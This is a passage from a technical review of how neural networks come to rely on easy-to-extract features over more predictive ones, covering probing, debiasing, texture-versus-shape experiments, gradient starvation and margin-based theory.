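A network's activations, which researchers often use to judge what it has learned, can give a distorted picture. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report two independent features through separate outputs, so that neither could replace the other. In the simplest experiment, the input was 32 bits. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other bits was odd.

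Lampinen and colleagues found that in networks that had learned both features perfectly, the easy feature explained far more of the variation in the last hidden layer than the hard one. This is partly because networks learn the easy feature first, but training on the hard feature first only narrowed the gap. A hard feature can also be computed in more ways, so a network may represent the parts it computes the answer from more strongly than the answer itself. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted the variation explained by every pattern of that feature's four bits.

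Networks don't always represent the easiest feature most strongly, though. ResNets trained to identify the colour, texture and shape of a single object represented shape most strongly, although they learned colour first and shape last.

A weakly represented feature can still affect the network's output. When Lampinen and colleagues shifted the activations along the direction for one feature, the network's answer about that feature flipped and its answer about the other did not. Flipping the answer about the hard feature took a smaller shift. But keeping only the activations' two main directions of variation would reduce accuracy at reading the hard feature to chance, while the easy feature would remain perfectly readable.

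The imbalance also affects any classifier later trained on these activations. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers to predict a label that the easy and hard features indicated equally often. At low predictivity the classifiers relied on both features equally, but as predictivity rose they increasingly favoured the easy one. A new last layer is therefore likely to favour the easy feature too, unless its training data contain enough examples where the two features conflict.

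### Debiased models and the limits of decoding

A feature can become easier to decode from a language model even as the model relies on it less. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) reports this for BERT, a pretrained language model, on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, the second sentence often follows if all its words appear in the first, so word overlap is a useful but imperfect shortcut. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" doesn't follow from "The judge thanked the lawyer", though the words are the same.

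Debiasing methods try to discourage such shortcuts. One trains a weak model to pick up the shortcut, then gives less weight to the training examples the weak model gets right. Mendelson and Belinkov tested the resulting models on sentence pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. They also measured *extractability*, how easily a probe can learn a feature from a model's representations. Their measure, compression, is the number of bits needed to state the labels without the representations divided by the number needed with them. A higher score means the feature is easier to extract.

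| Model | Accuracy where word overlap misleads | Compression for word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| BERT before training on the task | not tested | 1.9 |
| After ordinary training | 38.9% | 3.2 |
| After debiasing as described above | 75.3% | 4.8 |

In six of seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, the models that improved most on misleading examples tended to have more extractable shortcuts. In the seventh, where the shortcut was to treat negative words such as "not" as a sign of contradiction, the shortcut became more extractable even though some models became no more accurate. Each correlation was calculated from only six to eight models, and some were weak. But strengthening a single debiasing method also increased extractability. This may be because a model has to detect word overlap to treat overlapping sentences more cautiously, though the study doesn't test that explanation.

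A network need not use what a probe can decode, as Huang and Chang found with their vision transformer. The probe learns from labelled examples, so it can pick out information that the network ignores. Lampinen and colleagues could decode their easy feature with at least 98% accuracy even from an untrained network. Yunis could tell cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy from the middle layers of early-round networks, although those networks answered almost entirely by the digit. The accuracy for late-round networks was 69.3%. Yunis cautions that both figures are probably inflated because the probe was nearly as large as the network.

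### Training networks to disagree

Another way to find out whether a network could have learned the other feature is to train several classifiers on the same labels and reward them for making different predictions on other data. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) does this with a network that has several output heads on top of shared layers. All the heads learn to fit the training labels, and training rewards them for differing on unlabelled images that include conflict examples, such as cows on sand when every cow in the training set stood on grass.

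The training loss penalizes *mutual information* between the heads' answers on the unlabelled images, which measures how well one head's answer predicts another's. Rewarding disagreement would not work, because a head that always gave the opposite of another head's answer would disagree with it on every image while using the same feature. Their mutual information would be as high as if their answers were identical. If the unlabelled images combine animals and backgrounds evenly, a head that uses the animal and a head that uses the background give statistically independent answers, so the penalty is zero.

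In a small test with points on a plane, two heads first fitted the labelled data and then separated into rules based on different features. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) compares this method with a related one, D-BAT, which starts with an ordinary trained network and adds separate networks one at a time, each of which must disagree with the earlier ones. Both methods show that gradient training can reach the neglected solution when the loss favours it.

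The heads all fit the training labels, so someone still has to choose between them. Lee and colleagues choose by requesting labels for the images where the heads differ most. In tests where the competing features were all perfectly predictive in training, four such labels gave better results than two methods that fine-tuned a network on 128 labels.

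## Experiments that set ease of extraction against predictivity

When two features both predict every label, a network can rely on the one that is easier to extract without losing training accuracy. To measure how strongly networks prefer the easier feature, researchers have made it predict the wrong label on some examples, so that relying on it lowers accuracy.

### A linear feature against an XOR

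Hermann and Lampinen set ease of extraction against predictivity using 32-bit inputs. The first 16 bits contained an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract. The other 16 contained a hard feature based on XOR, which is true when exactly one of two bits is 1. Neither bit alone gives any information about the result, so a network needs a hidden layer to compute XOR.

Hermann and Lampinen trained five-layer fully connected networks on 256 examples. The hard feature always had a predictivity of 0.9, while the easy feature's ranged from 0.5 (chance) to 1. They then tested how much the networks relied on each feature, using data in which the other feature was unrelated to the label.

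When the easy feature had low predictivity, the networks relied on the XOR. At a predictivity of 0.8, they relied more on the easy feature, even though a rule using only the XOR would have been right 10 percentage points more often. The networks could learn the XOR from 256 examples when the easy feature was uninformative, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the shift.

Probes could decode the XOR reliably only from networks that used it, and nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. So networks that relied on the easy feature had mostly failed to learn the XOR.

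In another experiment in the same paper, which used the images of coloured and textured shapes, training favoured the more predictive feature. One feature predicted every label, and the share of images in which a second feature agreed with it ranged from 10% (no correlation) to 90%. Training always made the first feature more decodable. It usually left the second feature's decodability unchanged or reduced it, but raised it slightly at 90% agreement. The experiment measured decodability, not reliance, but its results suggest that ease of extraction doesn't always outweigh a 10-point gap in predictivity.

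### A noisy linear feature against perfect slabs

Shah and colleagues made their linear feature unreliable by moving 10% of its values into a narrow band around zero, where both labels are equally common. The best linear rule is right half the time in that band and 95% of the time overall. The data also contained 49 seven-slab features, each 100% predictive. Networks trained on the slab features alone reached 100% test accuracy.

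The researchers then trained six fully connected networks on the full data, with one or two hidden layers of 100 to 300 units:

| Data | Accuracy across the six networks |
|---|---|
| Training | 98.4% to 99.9% |
| Test | 94.0% to 94.9% |
| Test, all slabs randomized | 94.1% to 94.6% |
| Test, linear feature randomized | 49.7% to 49.8% |

Adding a simple but noisy feature therefore lowered these networks' test accuracy by about five points. The researchers had searched over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, and picked the networks that did best on validation data, so poorly chosen settings probably don't explain the drop.

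The linear feature accounts for only about 95% of the training labels, so given their training accuracy, the networks must have fitted most of the rest in some other way. They can't have learned the slab rules, because randomising the slabs at test time made no difference, so they probably memorised individual examples. In Du's data, the digit never determined the label, and the networks learned to use the photograph as well. Here the linear feature left only a tenth of the examples ambiguous, which may be few enough to memorise.

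### Longer codes and noisier inputs

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) extended the comparison to parity features much harder than an XOR. A parity feature depends on whether a hidden subset of bits contains an odd number of 1s, and XOR is the two-bit case. Paren made features less available by lengthening the string of bits, about half of which belonged to the subset, and less predictive by making them disagree with the label more often. The study compared fully connected networks with transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

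In one experiment, the data contained a perfectly predictive parity feature and five weak ones that were each right 60% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both architectures fitted the data almost perfectly. But when the weak features had four or six bits each, the networks struggled to use the perfect feature if it had ten or more bits. When the weak features were absent, both architectures could learn a perfect feature of 16 bits from the same number of examples.

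The ease of the weak features probably does not fully explain the networks' failures, because these features did the least harm when they were easiest. When they had two bits each, the networks failed only once the perfect feature reached 14 bits. Longer weak features also add more random bits, which may make it easier for the networks to memorise examples.

The outcome also depends on the amount of data. With at least 80,000 examples, both architectures learned to use the better of two features in every combination Paren tried. Transformers were generally less affected by noise than fully connected networks and more affected by the length of the code. The transformers also had about 35 times as many weights and were trained with different settings, so the architecture may not account for all of this difference.

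A simpler rule can also be the better predictor on the training distribution. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) computed labels from strings of bits, then flipped some of the bits at random before showing the strings to the network. Transformers often learned a rule that was close to the best possible on the noisy strings but wrong on clean ones. The researchers measured a rule's simplicity by its sensitivity, the average number of single-bit changes to an input that would change the answer. The best rule for noisy strings was rarely more sensitive than the true rule and often less sensitive.

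Peters and colleagues also set up a case in which a simple wrong rule was about as accurate on noisy data as the true one. The transformers got stuck on the wrong rule.

### Adjusting availability and predictivity separately

An XOR and a linear feature require different computations, so it is hard to say how much easier one is than the other. Hermann and colleagues built a generator that can make one feature more available than another by a chosen factor, without changing how well either predicts the label. It works as follows:

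1. Pick a label y, either +1 or −1.
2. Draw two numbers, z_s for the shortcut feature and z_c for the core feature, from a Gaussian distribution with means yμ_s and yμ_c, variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.6.
3. Give each number i its own random direction w_i in a space of 100 dimensions, and multiply by an *amplification* α_i to get α_i w_i z_i.
4. Optionally, pass either result through a random network. The number of layers is the feature's *nesting*.
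5. Add the two results to get the input x.

The sign of each number is a guess at the label, and its predictivity depends only on the mean, μ. A mean of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.90, and a mean of 1.04 gives 0.85. Amplification doesn't change the sign, so it doesn't change the predictivity.

Since both features contain some information, even an ideal classifier would make some use of the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with the optimal classifier. They evaluate both on a grid of n = 900 pairs of z_s and z_c. If ŷ is the classifier's answer, written as +1 or −1, then

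reliance = (1/n) × ( |Σ ŷ sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ sign(z_c)| )

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier.

Reliance is 1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut, −1 for one that uses only the core feature, and 0 for one that uses both equally.

If the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.90, the optimal classifier gives z_c about 2.5 times the weight of z_s and is right 90.7% of the time. Its reliance is about −0.67, so a network that used both features equally would have a shortcut bias of 0.67. A positive bias means that a network uses the shortcut more than the optimal classifier does, but not necessarily more than it uses the core feature.

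When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, eight-layer networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they were also biased towards a shortcut that was less predictive than the core feature. Hermann and colleagues conclude that availability can override predictivity. They plot the decision boundary of a network with a shortcut bias of 0.53. At predictivities of 0.85 and 0.90, a network with that bias would give the shortcut far too much weight but still rely slightly more on the core feature.

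They then varied the network's design:

- **Depth.** With the shortcut amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, and predictivities of 0.85 and 0.90, deeper networks had a larger shortcut bias.
- **Nonlinearity.** With an amplification ratio of 32 and both predictivities at 0.9, networks with ReLU or tanh activation functions had a larger bias than linear ones. Linear networks were relatively unbiased in general, while a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce a bias, in line with the paper's mathematical analysis of wide two-layer networks.
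- **Nesting.** When the two features had the same amplification, networks favoured the one that had passed through fewer random layers.

In an image version, z_s set the colour of a circle and z_c the colour of a square, and the researchers placed both shapes at random positions without overlap. The size of each shape served as its amplification. With both predictivities at 0.9, a ResNet-18 trained from random weights became more biased towards the circle as the circle grew. With the circle at four times its original relative size, the bias remained even when the circle's colour was less predictive than the square's. This could help explain why networks use backgrounds, which often fill more of a photograph than the object does.

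### Birds, faces and backgrounds

Researchers can control how often the background of a photograph agrees with the label, but it is harder to know how well a network could do with the object alone. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify the birds in Waterbirds images. They set the predictivity of the bird type to 0.99 and varied the predictivity of the background. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on images where bird and background agreed and fell sharply where they conflicted. An optimal classifier's answers would have changed much less. The same happened with CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, when the network had to predict the label "attractive" and the competing feature was whether the person was smiling.

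The researchers attribute the excess reliance to availability. But their optimal classifier is given the true type of bird, whereas the network had to learn to recognise birds from 1,200 photographs. A network that often misidentifies the bird can improve its accuracy by using the background, even if the true type of bird is almost perfectly predictive. So this comparison can't distinguish a bias towards backgrounds from difficulty in recognising birds.

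Changing the background directly gives better evidence. Hermann and colleagues removed patches of it, turned it grey, blurred it or added noise, and left the bird intact. Networks trained on these images relied more on the bird, even though the background matched the label as often as before. Enlarging the bird had the same effect, but this both hides the background and makes the bird easier to see. The manipulations also affected a ResNet-50 that was pretrained on ImageNet and had all but its last layer frozen, although pretraining reduced the reliance on backgrounds.

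Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, tried to measure availability in image datasets without inferring it from a network's predictions. They scored each labelling of the images by how closely it matched the patterns a network fits fastest during training. In datasets including Waterbirds and CelebA, the shortcut feature was less predictive than the core feature but scored higher on availability.

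However, this measure partly depends on predictivity. The linear networks that Lim and colleagues analyse learn a shortcut quickly because most of the training examples share it. In their version of Waterbirds, for example, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background. If every bird did, grouping the images by bird or by background would give the same two groups, so the groups' relative sizes could not explain a preference for either feature.

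### Texture and shape in ImageNet

The most widely cited example of a feature preference in photographs comes from Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They made 1,280 of the conflict images described earlier, such as the cat with elephant skin, and had people and four convolutional networks sort them into 16 categories. The table shows how often people and each network classified the images by shape or by texture, counting only answers that matched one of the two.

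| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These results would show that ease of extraction outweighed predictivity only if texture predicted ImageNet's labels less well than shape, which the conflict test doesn't measure. Other results in the paper suggest that local patterns are highly predictive. A network that used only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct label among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet images, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

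Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the label. The patch-based network reached only 10.0% accuracy when trained and tested on these images. When a ResNet-50 trained on them classified the conflict images, 81% of the answers that matched either shape or texture matched shape, up from 22%. The same architecture can therefore learn to rely mainly on shape when texture doesn't predict the label.

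Burgert and colleagues argue that the original test exaggerated the difference between people and networks. They identify three problems with it:

- The "texture" also contained colours and local shapes, such as parts of an object's outline.
- Texture covered the whole image, including the background, while the shape occupied only part of it. Given what Hermann and colleagues found about object size, this could favour texture by itself.
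- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the silhouettes of objects, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

Burgert and colleagues replaced the icons with written names and tested 20 people on images with one feature suppressed. The figures below give each viewer's accuracy on the altered images as a share of that viewer's accuracy on the original images.

| | Texture smoothed away | Small patches shuffled |
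|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 61.8% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 94.9% | 75.8% |

CLIP learns from images paired with text, and its results here were close to people's. The large difference between the two ResNet-50s shows that training can change what a network relies on without a change in architecture.

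People also lost more accuracy from shuffling than from smoothing, which fits the objection by Jiang and colleagues that shuffling does more damage. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that neither method removes a feature completely and that both can leave artefacts that affect the results.

They also trained ResNet-50s on medical and satellite images. Compared with networks trained on ordinary photographs, those trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on satellite images relied more on texture. Colour is useful for diagnosis in many medical images, and fields and residential areas have distinctive textures. So the features a network relies on seem to depend partly on which ones are informative in its domain.

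The dispute has continued in 2026. Kim and colleagues report that a ResNet-50's texture preference falls from 0.77 on the original test to 0.49 on their rebuilt one, where 0.5 means no preference. The new test scores how highly a network ranks the right category for each cue, so a result near 0.5 suggests that the network recognises shapes and textures about equally well when each is clear. The network might still favour one over the other if they conflicted in an ordinary photograph. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) still uses the original images and treats the texture bias of traditional convolutional networks as established, though it notes that the results vary considerably between objects.

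### From unequal features to an exact tie

Hermann and colleagues found the effects of amplification, nonlinearity and object size when both features were equally predictive, with a predictivity of 0.9. They tested depth with a less predictive shortcut, so it takes some extrapolation to say that deeper networks would also prefer the shortcut more strongly when the features are equally predictive.

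In their generator, a classifier that combines two features with predictivities of 0.9 is right about 92% of the time, so a network that neglects one of them loses accuracy. If both features are always right, the second adds no accuracy and there is even less reason to learn it, so the preference for the more available feature should be at least as strong. This is consistent with the slab experiments, in which Shah and colleagues' networks relied entirely on the linear feature both when it was perfectly predictive and when it was right only 95% of the time.

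The amount of accuracy that networks lose is less useful for predicting other cases, because it depends on the features, the network and the number of examples. It was at least 10 points for the XOR and 5 for the slabs. When the features are equally predictive, networks lose no accuracy by relying on either one. Extra data of the same kind corrected the choice for Paren, but it can't do so when the features are tied.

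The experiments on photographs provide less guidance. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds images in which bird and background both predicted the label perfectly. The network used both features, perhaps because it had already learned to recognize many birds from ImageNet. A feature that is hard for a new network to learn may be easy for a pretrained one, so predicting which feature a network will rely on requires measuring each feature's availability to that network at the start of the new training, after any pretraining.

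## How training dynamics let one feature get ahead

Gradient descent computes how a small change in each weight would affect the training loss, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this step many times.

### A head start in a model with two weights

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and the input is the pair (a₁y, a₂y). Each number reveals the label on its own, but the two differ in size. A linear model multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results and answers with the sign of the total. Its *margin*, the output multiplied by the correct label, is

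m = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂.

The cross-entropy loss, a common training loss for classifiers, is then log(1 + e^(−m)). A gradient step of size η changes the weights by

Δw₁ = ηa₁g and Δw₂ = ηa₂g, where g = 1/(1 + e^m).

The factor g is the same for both weights, so if they start at zero, their ratio is always a₁ to a₂. Each feature contributes its size times its weight to the margin, so the ratio of the contributions is a₁² to a₂². With a₁ = 4 and a₂ = 1, the first feature contributes 16 times as much as the second. On a conflict example such as (4, −1), the model therefore predicts the class that the first feature indicates.

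The factor g also sets the strength of the training signal. It starts at 0.5 and falls as the margin grows. When the loss has dropped to 0.01, g is about 0.01 and the margin is 4.6, but the weaker feature contributes only 0.27 to it. In a model trained for the same number of small steps on the weaker feature alone, that feature would contribute 1.68. The stronger feature reduces the loss so quickly that it removes most of the signal for learning the weaker one.

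A second layer widens the gap. Suppose each weight is the product of two trainable numbers that both start at 0.1. Each number grows at a rate proportional to the other, so the weights grow exponentially, and the larger feature's weight grows faster. By the time the loss reaches 0.01, the larger feature contributes about 140 times as much as the smaller one. This may be one reason deeper networks had a larger shortcut bias in the experiments of Hermann and colleagues.

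### Gradient starvation

Researchers call this loss of signal *gradient starvation*. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which applied it to features that differ in frequency. In the paper's simplified data, every example of a class has one feature, and only some also have a second. The network learns the rarer feature more slowly because the common one is present.

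Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the idea to features that differ in strength. They trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units on points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the data. Longer training, dropout, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and a different optimizer did not restore the curved boundary.

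"Gradient Starvation" proves a theorem about very wide networks, whose outputs are almost a linear function of the weights. The paper defines features as the main directions in which the training examples push the weights, and a feature's strength as the size of that push. One feature starves another if making the first stronger lowers the trained network's response to the second. The theorem shows that this happens under cross-entropy loss with weight decay when there are two classes and two features of unequal strength.

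However, the proof assumes that each feature belongs mainly to its own group of examples, with only slight overlap. In an exact tie, both features are present in every example. In the two-weight model, every input multiplied by its label is the same pair (4, 1), so under the definition there is only one feature, a mix of the two, and no other feature for it to starve. The theorem therefore doesn't cover that model, although the falling signal is easy to see there.

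Pezeshki and colleagues also proposed a remedy, *spectral decoupling*, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on large outputs. They tested it on coloured digits, where colour agreed with the label in 80% or 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Test accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%, against a maximum of 75% because a quarter of the labels were wrong. The network still used colour, but its colour-based predictions were less confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh them. The researchers chose the method's settings using the test images, which makes the gain look larger than it would be in practice.

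The penalty would not help in the two-weight model, because any loss that depends only on the output changes the two weights in the ratio 4 to 1, so their contributions stay at 16 to 1.

### Why a slab feature gets no early signal

Features of the same size can also differ in how much signal they provide at the start of training. Shah and colleagues proved this for data with one linear coordinate, one 3-slab coordinate, and d − 2 coordinates of random noise. The linear coordinate is +1 for one label and −1 for the other. The slab coordinate is 0 for one label and either −1 or +1 for the other.

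At the start of training, the noise largely determines which inputs activate a given hidden unit. The first change to that unit's weight on a coordinate is therefore roughly proportional to the average of the label times the coordinate. This average is 1 for the linear coordinate and 0 for the slab, because the values on the slab's two sides cancel. The slab can provide a signal only once a hidden unit responds differently to its two sides, and by then the linear coordinate has already reduced the loss.

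The theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The network has one hidden layer of k ReLU units. Training changes only the first layer, and the output weights stay fixed at ±1/√k.
- The first-layer weights start at random values with variance 1/(dk log⁴ d).
- The number of training examples is at least of order d², and d is at least of order √k log k.
- The loss is the hinge loss, which is zero once the margin reaches 1. Training uses large batches and a number of steps that doesn't grow with d.

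With high probability, the network then makes few test errors, and each hidden unit has weights of these sizes:

| Coordinate | Size of the weight after training |
|---|---|
| Linear | about 2/√k |
| 3-slab | at most of order 1/(√(dk) log d) |
| All noise coordinates together | at most of order 1/(√k log d) |

The weight on the linear coordinate is larger than the weight on the slab by a factor of order √d or more, and the slab weights hardly move from their starting values. The linear weights are also large enough to stop training. About half of the k units have positive output weights, and each contributes (1/√k) × (2/√k) = 2/k to the output for a positive example. Together they contribute about 1, the margin at which the hinge loss reaches zero.

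The result holds even when the two classes are much closer together on the linear coordinate than on the slab, so size alone does not explain it. But it describes inputs with a very large number of dimensions, d. For finite d, the linear weight is 2/√k times (1 − c/√log d) for some constant c, and the c/√log d term shrinks extremely slowly as d grows.

### Fast and slow patterns in very wide networks

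The *neural tangent kernel* gives a more general way to calculate which features a network learns first. For two inputs x and x′, it is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where ∇f(x) lists how much the output for x would change with each weight. The kernel measures how far a training step on one input also changes the output for the other. In an extremely wide network it stays almost constant during training.

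Lim and colleagues explain the order of learning by using the kernel to split the training labels into separate patterns, each with a number λ called its eigenvalue. Under squared-error loss with learning rate η, the remaining error in a pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt) over time t. If one pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of another, the slower pattern still has 63% of its initial error when the faster one is down to 1%.

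Hermann and colleagues used the kernel to study how predictivity and availability trade off in wide two-layer networks. Each feature in their generator has an amplification a, which sets its availability, and a mean μ, which sets its predictivity. They calculated how sensitive the learned function is to a change in the scale of each feature. For a ReLU network, the direction of the bias is the sign of

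(a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²)(a₁ − a₂).

A positive sign means a bias towards the more available feature, and a negative sign means a bias towards the less available one. If the features are equally predictive but differ in availability, the sign is positive.

Suppose feature 1 is twice as available as feature 2, so a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 1, and feature 2 has a predictivity of 84% (μ₂ = 1.0).

| Predictivity of feature 1 | μ₁ | a₁²μ₁² | a₂²μ₂² | Bias towards |
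|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.6 | 1.44 | 1.00 | feature 1 |
| 66% | 0.4 | 0.64 | 1.00 | feature 2 |

The break-even point is μ₁ = 0.5, or a predictivity of 69%. By this rule, doubling a feature's availability can offset a predictivity deficit of up to 15 percentage points.

The rule treats the network as infinitely wide, replaces the true ReLU kernel with a quadratic formula, and assumes that the examples of each class vary very little around their mean. The last assumption conflicts with the table, because a feature with so little variation would predict the label almost perfectly, not 73% of the time. It fits an exact tie better. Lim and colleagues also object to it, because examples in real datasets vary a good deal within each group.

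The rule also gives only the direction of the bias. The sensitivities to the two features are equal in size until the ninth derivative. In the first row of the table, rescaling one feature by a tenth instead of rescaling the other would change the similarity between the old and new functions by only about 10⁻¹⁴, out of a maximum of 1. An effect that small can't explain the large biases in the experiments.

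### When scale matters to a linear model

Hermann and colleagues also proved that linear networks are unbiased with respect to availability, which seems to contradict the 16-to-1 ratio in the two-weight model. But their theorem concerns sensitivity, not reliance. The linear function in their analysis is proportional to

a₁μ₁x₁ + a₂μ₂x₂.

Each input xᵢ is the underlying feature zᵢ multiplied by aᵢ, so the function weights the underlying features in the ratio a₁²μ₁ to a₂²μ₂. For equally predictive features with amplifications of 4 and 1, this ratio is again 16 to 1. In the sensitivity test, rescaling a feature changes only the overall size of this function, so the measured sensitivity is zero for both features.

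In their experiments, by contrast, they measured the answers of trained networks and found that linear ones were relatively unbiased. The classes overlapped because each feature had a predictivity of at most 0.9. With overlapping classes, a linear model's cross-entropy loss has a single lowest point. If a feature is made 4 times larger, dividing its weight by 4 gives exactly the same answers. A feature's scale therefore affects how quickly training reaches the lowest point, but not the model's answers there.

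If the features separate the classes perfectly, scaling up any weights that classify every example correctly lowers the loss further, so no finite weights minimize it. Many different combinations of features can bring the loss as close to zero as desired. Gradient descent settles on the *max-margin* solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

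In the two-weight model, the smallest weights that satisfy 4w₁ + w₂ = 1 are w₁ = 4/17 and w₂ = 1/17. The two features then contribute 16/17 and 1/17, the same ratio as before. A larger feature can produce a given margin with a smaller weight, so the max-margin solution relies more on it. Linear networks should therefore be sensitive to scale in an exact tie, even though they are nearly unbiased when classes overlap.

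### Margins and small weights

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that the preference for small weights can favour a shortcut even when only the core feature predicts the label perfectly. Their inputs contain a core feature equal to the label, a shortcut that is ten times as large and agrees with the label 90% of the time, and 298 coordinates of random noise.

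They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples, then tested it on data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Training accuracy was 100%, but test accuracy stayed below 40% even after 50,000 epochs. The model was correct on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut was right and about 30% of those where it was wrong. It had fitted the training examples where the shortcut was wrong by using the noise to memorise them.

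Memorising a few exceptions can take smaller weights than using the core feature. With many noise coordinates, each exception has a nearly unique noise pattern, and small weights across those coordinates add up to a large margin for that example. The same weights have little effect on other examples, because the contributions from their noise mostly cancel out.

Puli and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the shortcut contributes more than the core feature if exceptions make up less than a tenth of the examples, there are enough noise coordinates for each exception, and the shortcut is large enough. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples. The theorem assumes at least one exception. With no exceptions, and ignoring the noise, the smallest weights would make the shortcut contribute 100 times as much as the core feature.

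They propose training for equal margins on all examples. A linear model that relies on the shortcut has larger margins on examples where the shortcut is right than on examples where it is wrong, so equal margins force the model to use only the core feature. This works only if the shortcut is wrong on some training examples. If both features predict every training label perfectly, a model can have equal margins on every example while using either feature or any mixture of them.

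Lim and colleagues argue that shortcuts have causes other than max-margin solutions. They prove that as the output penalty in spectral decoupling becomes very strong, a linear network's relative reliance on its features approaches that under squared-error loss. Squared-error loss can also produce a shortcut, because it leads the network to rely more on features that are common in the data.

Their formula shows when this happens. Suppose the data form clusters whose centres are at right angles to one another and at distance 1 from the origin. If a cluster contains a share π of the examples, and the variance within clusters is σ², the network's weight in the direction of that cluster has size

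π / (σ² + π).

With a within-cluster variance of 0.1, a cluster with 90% of the examples gets a weight of 0.90 and one with 10% gets 0.50. With a variance of 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91. The larger cluster therefore has a clear advantage only if the variance is large enough. The formula, like their measure of availability, can't explain a preference between two features that always agree.

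### Networks that prefer a single linear feature

In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) extended the margin argument from linear models to ReLU networks. In their data, one coordinate separates the classes with a single cut, because it is at least γ for one label and at most −γ for the other, where γ is 1 or more. There can be any number of other coordinates, at least one of which also determines the label, but only through a nonlinear rule. As in a 3-slab feature, the possible values of such a coordinate include 0 for one label and both −1 and +1 for the other. Given the label, the coordinates are independent of one another.

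For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, they proved that there is only one max-margin solution. Up to a constant factor, it computes

max(0, 1 + γx₁) − max(0, 1 − γx₁),

where x₁ is the linear coordinate. All the other features are absent from the formula, however many there are. An earlier result shows that if training with cross-entropy loss converges, it converges to a max-margin solution.

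The theorem by Shah and colleagues covers a single slab and a few training steps with a fixed output layer. Morwani and colleagues allow many nonlinear features and train both layers, but they assume infinite width and that training converges. Their main result also applies only to networks whose hidden units change substantially during training. For networks whose kernel stays fixed, they proved a similar result on a much narrower dataset, where the linear feature is at least seven times as large as the others.

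The two papers reach seemingly opposite conclusions about margins because they define the margin differently. Shah and colleagues define it as the distance from an example to the decision boundary in the input space. They argue that a large-margin network would use both the linear feature and the slab, and that training fails to find such a network. Morwani and colleagues define it as the size of the network's output when its weights have a fixed total size, and they prove that the max-margin network uses only the linear feature. A network can have a large margin by the second definition and a small one by the first, as Pezeshki and colleagues also point out.

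Morwani and colleagues tested their account on photographs by training one-hidden-layer networks on the activations of a frozen, pretrained ResNet-50. For Waterbirds, they identified three directions among the 2,048 activations that largely determined the network's answer. Replacing everything outside these directions with activations from another image changed only 7% of the answers, while replacing what was inside them changed 36%. A second network, trained without the three directions, was 89.9% accurate, compared with 90.3% for the first. The first network had therefore left a lot of useful information almost unused. The test doesn't show whether the three directions represent the background or the bird, or whether they are simpler than the rest.

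### Full batches and mini-batches

The accounts so far mostly leave out the randomness of training. At each step, most networks train on a mini-batch, a small random group of examples, rather than on the whole dataset. Li and colleagues use evolutionary game theory to study whether this randomness affects which feature a network comes to rely on.

In one game-theoretic model of training, each example is a player with two strategies: its gradient can mainly train either the part of the network that detects the core feature or the part that detects the shortcut. An example's payoff is the drop in its own loss. In each round, more examples adopt the strategy with the higher payoff, and a few switch at random.

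If every step uses the full dataset, the payoff for an example that follows the core feature depends on the average over all examples, most of which may follow the shortcut. A random mini-batch may contain mostly examples that follow the core feature, and their payoff is then higher. Li and colleagues proved, under their assumptions, that in the long run all examples adopt the shortcut strategy with full batches and the core strategy with mini-batches. A further result links noise in the data to a larger shortcut bias and noise in the optimization to a smaller one.

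The proofs assume that the network has separate parts for the two features. Li and colleagues found some support for this in a small network trained on coloured digits, where colour agreed with the label 90% of the time. Three of the 32 units in its last hidden layer were enough to identify the digit class, and a different unit was enough to identify the colour.

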